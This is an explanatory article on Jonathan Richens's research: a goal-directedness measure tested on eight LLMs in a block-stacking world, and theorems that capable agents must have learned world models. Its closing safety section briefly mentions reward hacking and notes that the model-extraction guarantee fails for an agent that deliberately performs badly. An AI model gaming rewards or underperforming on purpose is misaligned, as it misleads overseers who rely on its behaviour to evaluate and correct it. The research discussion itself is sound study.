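Behaviour can still show how fully a system uses its abilities on a given task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

GD = (R − R₀) / (R\* − R₀),

where R is the model's average score, R₀ is the score from random actions, and R\* is the score the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, the model's measuring skill is good enough for 17 cm, and it actually reaches 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 0.75. A model with poor skills can still score 1 if it does its best.

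The researchers, including Richens and Bellot, tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The models worked in a text-based world with three, four or five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. They could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading had a random error of about 10 per cent. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and others were to divide all the blocks into two towers of similar height. In the tasks that required the models to carry out such a plan, one action in five was replaced by a random one. Each model attempted each task 30 times for each number of blocks. The researchers estimated R\* from separate tests of skills such as measuring and planning.

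No model was clearly fully goal-directed on the tasks that required measurement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and given the large uncertainty, they may have been fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it took no more and built a poor pair of towers.

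The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation than when the models had to manage the whole task, so longer conversations did not fully explain the drop. The ranking of the models was similar across tasks, which suggests the measure captures a fairly stable property. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its skills allowed.

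A low score does not necessarily mean a model lacks motivation, because developers often train models to give short answers and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block many times. The study covered only one simple environment. It left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's responses, and the models it tested are now several generations old. Its method is therefore more useful today than its ranking of models.

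*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes of a model's internal activity, partly because a model that repeatedly fails may lack the ability rather than the goal. The use of probes is also consistent with Bellot and colleagues' conclusion about the limits of behavioural evidence.

### Present role

Richens has continued to work on world models, including the theorems on what capable agents must have learned. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (February 2026) explores whether language models can serve as partial world models, limited to the actions a situation makes possible, and so help agents search for good plans more efficiently. As of May 2026, Richens's forum profile listed him as a research scientist on Google DeepMind's alignment team.

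## The theorems that capable agents must have learned world models

Researchers have long disagreed about whether an intelligent agent needs a world model. In *Intelligence without representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that it does not. He proposed that the world is its own best model, so intelligent behaviour will emerge without any internal representation if an agent keeps sensing and reacting. Many later AI systems seem to support him, because they handle a wide range of tasks without a built-in model of the environment. In its slides, Causal Incentives (2024) adds that causal world models are hard to learn and seem unnecessarily powerful, but also notes that humans use causal models, which help with planning and adapting to new situations.

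Richens has proved two theorems that capable agents must have learned a world model, however their developers designed or trained them. The 2024 theorem, which he proved with Everitt, is about agents that cope with changes in their environment. The 2025 theorem, with Abel, Bellot and Everitt, is about agents that can pursue many different goals in one environment.

### Adapting to change

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it performs well under a large enough set of distributional shifts. These shifts are differences between the conditions in which an agent is trained and those in which it is used, and the theorem treats them as interventions. It measures performance by regret, the gap between the agent's expected score and the best possible expected score in the same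 conditions.

The proof infers probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent bets on whether a hidden variable Y is 0 or 1, and wins the same amount for either correct bet. An experimenter sets Y to 0 with probability q, otherwise leaves it alone, and tells the agent the value of q. The chance that Y is 1 is then (1 − q)P(Y = 1), where P(Y = 1) is the probability without the intervention. A perfect agent bets on 1 when this chance is more than one half, and on 0 when it is less. If the experimenter gradually raises q and the bet flips at q = 0.375, then 0.625 × P(Y = 1) = 0.5, so the experimenter can work out that P(Y = 1) is 0.8 without seeing Y.

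The same method can show whether another variable X influences Y. The experimenter runs the test once with X forced to 1 and once with X forced to 0. If the bet flips at q = 0.375 in the first case and q = 0.167 in the second, then the probability that Y is 1 is 0.8 in the first and 0.6 in the second, so X must influence Y. Correlations alone could not establish this, because they could look the same if Y influenced X. The general proof starts with the variables that directly affect the agent's score and works back through their causes. It recovers the arrows and probabilities for everything that influences the score, including variables the agent never observes.

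If the agent is imperfect, the recovered model is approximate, and for small regret the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to the regret. The recovered diagram may miss weak influences, but every arrow in it also exists in the true diagram. The theorem holds for "almost all" environments, and the exceptions require finely tuned parameter values. One exception is an environment where a variable affects how much the score varies but not its average, so the agent's best choice never depends on that variable.

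Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out a good policy for any such shift. The same model can be used for any other objective in that environment without more data. They suggest this could explain how an AI system with a narrow training objective acquires more general abilities.

The theorem also limits what training can achieve. Suppose an AI learns to predict flu from fever, using only records of how often the two occur together. These records do not show whether flu causes fever or fever causes flu. If every patient then takes a drug that suppresses fever, the correct prediction depends on which is true, because the drug would prevent flu only if fever caused it. No training method can guarantee good predictions under all such shifts unless the data or some further assumption establishes the direction of cause and effect.

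Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, one of which caused the other. They simulated the agents instead of training them. An agent chose at random between two decisions whenever the worse one kept the agent's regret within a set limit. When the limit was 30 per cent of the difference in expected score between the decisions, the method found the right causal direction in about 90 per cent of environments, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The method therefore tolerates some regret, but the environments were tiny, and the researchers gave the method the list of variables and the agent's scoring rule.

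ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, selected the paper by Richens and Everitt for an oral presentation in 2024.

### Objections to the 2024 theorem

The theorem covers only decisions that do not change the environment the score depends on, such as labelling an image. This excludes most of what a robot does. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend further, because the restriction mainly simplified their proofs. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since proved a version for agents whose actions do affect their environment. Their example is a robot in an industrial plant that moves around, uses tools and transforms products.

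The theorem also requires the agent to cope with an intervention on any variable in the environment, and with any random mixture of such interventions. Few real agents are likely to be this robust. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer shifts to have learned part of the causal model, but they do not prove it.

A forum post, *An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"*, objects that the theorem assumes the agent is told what has changed, whereas real agents have to find this out through their senses. Richens agreed that the assumption is unnatural, but replied that adapting to an unknown shift is strictly harder than adapting to a known one. An agent that can adapt without being told could also adapt when told, by ignoring the information, so the theorem applies to it too.

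This reply is logically sound, but it may mean that the theorem covers few agents. In the betting example, the agent sees nothing before it bets. Even a perfect reasoner could not know when to change its bet unless someone told it the value of q.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must work out from experience which environment they are in. It proves that if two environments require different actions in the same situation, an agent that does well in both must have different information in its memory in each environment when it reaches that situation.

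They tested this with agents that walked down a corridor to a fork and had to reach the end of either the upper or the lower arm. In some episodes the "up" and "down" controls were swapped, and most of the agents had to discover this for themselves. Agents without memory succeeded only 19 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for choosing an arm at random. They often hesitated at the fork until time ran out. Agents with memory succeeded 75 to 88 per cent of the time. When they came back to the fork after trying an arm, a simple classifier could predict from their internal states, with at least 97 per cent accuracy, whether the controls were swapped.

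However, this does not show that a competent agent's memory must contain a whole world model. To recover the environment's dynamics from memory, Yamin and colleagues also assume that the memory holds enough information to predict how well each action would serve a set of extra test goals.

### Pursuing many goals

The 2025 theorem is about a single environment with fixed rules. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask whether there is "a model-free shortcut to human-level AI". They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that every state can be reached from every other. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P. A world model, in this setting, is a set of estimates of these transition probabilities.

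The agent receives goals made up of sub-goals, which it must achieve in order. A goal can offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The goal depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest alternative. The failure rate δ limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible one. If δ is 0.5, the agent's chance of achieving any goal up to depth n is at least half the best possible chance.

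Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, the error is at most 0.10 when n = 101 and at most 0.01 when n = 10,001. An agent that can pursue long enough sequences of sub-goals must therefore have learned an accurate model, even if it often fails.

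The estimates come from either-or goals. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens with probability 0.7, and an observer wants to recover this number from the robot's behaviour. The observer gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- Turn left, then push the door 50 times and have it open at most k times.
- Turn right, then push the door 50 times and have it open more than k times.

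The robot's first turn shows which alternative it chose. If k is small, the door will probably open more than k times, so a perfect robot turns right. As the observer raises k, the robot switches to turning left at k = 35, which is the median number of openings. The formula for the estimate gives (35 − 0.5)/50 = 0.69. This goal has depth 101 because it consists of the first turn plus two steps for each of the 50 pushes, making the push and getting the required result.

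A robot with δ = 0.5 may choose the less likely alternative, but only if that alternative is at least half as likely to succeed as the other. It must therefore switch at 34, 35 or 36, which gives an estimate between 0.67 and 0.71. The general bound is looser and allows an error of about 0.09 here.

The agent need not have learned much about rare events. If the door opened only 1 per cent of the time, the bound for the same depth and failure rate would be 2 percentage points, twice the probability itself. Higher success rates or longer goals require more detailed knowledge.

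An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes does not need a world model. It has to know which action is most likely to lead to the desired next state, but not how likely that is. If every action has the same chance of success, any choice is optimal, whether that chance is 1 per cent or 99 per cent. Richens and colleagues use this case to prove that the choices of a perfect short-sighted agent cannot be used to narrow the possible range of any transition probability.

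Together, the two theorems imply that adapting to new environments takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Transition probabilities describe how the present state and action affect the next state, but they generally do not show whether one feature of a state causes another at the same moment. An agent can plan for any goal without this causal knowledge, but needs it to adapt to every intervention on those features.

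### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on random sequences of 500 to 10,000 steps, with ten agents for each length. With the procedure's depth set to 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000.

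Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee about any of them. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate models from the better-trained agents. As goal depth increased, the average error fell at about the rate the theorem gives for the worst-case error. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the procedure to work in practice.

However, the agents were built with explicit world models and used them to plan. The procedure relied only on the agents' choices, not on these models. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from behaviour, but it does not test whether agents built without a model acquire one.

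### A model in the policy

Yamin and colleagues cite the 2025 paper as *General agents need world models*, by Richens, Everitt and Abel. The version with "contain" instead of "need" in the title also lists Bellot as an author and orders the names differently. "Contain" is closer to what the theorem proves, which is that the agent's policy encodes a model. The theorem does not prove that the agent uses the model to plan.

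*An Illustrated Summary* had already raised this issue with the 2024 theorem. Its author considers "world model" misleading because the term suggests a distinct part of the agent's mind that it consults when it thinks. The recovered model also depends on which variables the observer chooses to ask about, whereas an agent's own model would have its own concepts. The author prefers to say the method reveals the agent's implied causal beliefs about a given set of variables, and still calls this "a very cool result". Richens and colleagues accept the main limitation in the 2025 paper, stating that the theorem does not show how the agent uses the model or support deeper claims about what the agent knows.

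The theorem therefore only partly answers Brooks. An agent with no explicit representation of the world could still satisfy the theorem, as long as its responses to different goals contain the information about the world. But a general agent has to learn how its environment behaves even if its designers leave out an explicit model. Richens and colleagues conclude that this removes a key reason for preferring model-free designs.

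The result is also stronger than the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which people often cite as proof that every good controller must contain a model of what it controls. A controller that does the same thing in every state can satisfy that theorem, even though its behaviour contains no information about the system.

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and never chooses at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions for failure rates below one half. The limit is necessary for this kind of proof because an agent that answered every either-or question by tossing a coin could have a failure rate of one half and reveal nothing. Cifuentes also simplifies the questions for agents that do not randomise. Each alternative in the original proof covers many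 possible sequences of successes and failures, but one sequence per alternative is enough.

Cifuentes calls the result for partly hidden environments "somewhat counterintuitive", since it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. It holds because the goals refer to the real state of the environment, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. The goals also have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach the right place. Only the first decision matters, and to make it well the agent must know the transition probability.

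If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, the agent could do well without knowing the hidden environment. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on which goals count as a test of general ability. Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of simple tasks would also suffice, but leave identifying them to future work.

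### Consequences for AI safety

Both papers argue that the theorems could help people oversee AI systems. Richens and Everitt address the worry that AI will increasingly control systems people do not understand, arguing that if an AI controls a system robustly enough, people can extract an interpretable causal model of that system from the AI's behaviour. They also answer critics who consider causal definitions of harm, deception and fairness impractical because the necessary models are hard to learn. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent must already have learned such a model, which could then support measures such as the one in *Counterfactual harm*.

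Richens and colleagues make a similar argument about proposals to check an agent's plans against an accurate model of the world. These proposals could fail if agents become highly capable before people have such a model. The 2025 theorem guarantees that people can extract one from a sufficiently capable agent, and that the model's accuracy improves as the agent gets better at long-term goals. Richens and colleagues point out that problems such as reward hacking, where an agent scores well in a way its designers did not intend, also become important as agents get better at these goals.

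The 2025 procedure is not yet practical. It needs a list of possible states and estimates each transition separately, which is feasible for 20 states but not for the real world. Richens and colleagues call for methods that work on a larger scale. The guarantee also holds only if the agent competently pursues the goals in the test, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately performs badly. The procedure recovers how the environment works rather than the agent's beliefs about it. To recover those beliefs, an observer must instead assume that the agent has a world model and acts fairly consistently with it.

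These results are compatible with the limits Bellot, Richens and Everitt derived on predicting agents, because those limits apply when the observer sees the agent in only one or a few environments. The theorems assume the observer can test the agent under a large set of shifts or goals.

Richens and colleagues also conclude that training an agent to achieve a wide range of long-term goals is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment, and possibly much harder. If the world is too complex or unpredictable to model, nobody can guarantee that an agent will achieve such goals. The agent will have to keep learning as it acts, and how fast it can interact with the world will limit its progress. It could still succeed at particular tasks, since humans often manage new ones using rules of thumb or comparisons with familiar cases.
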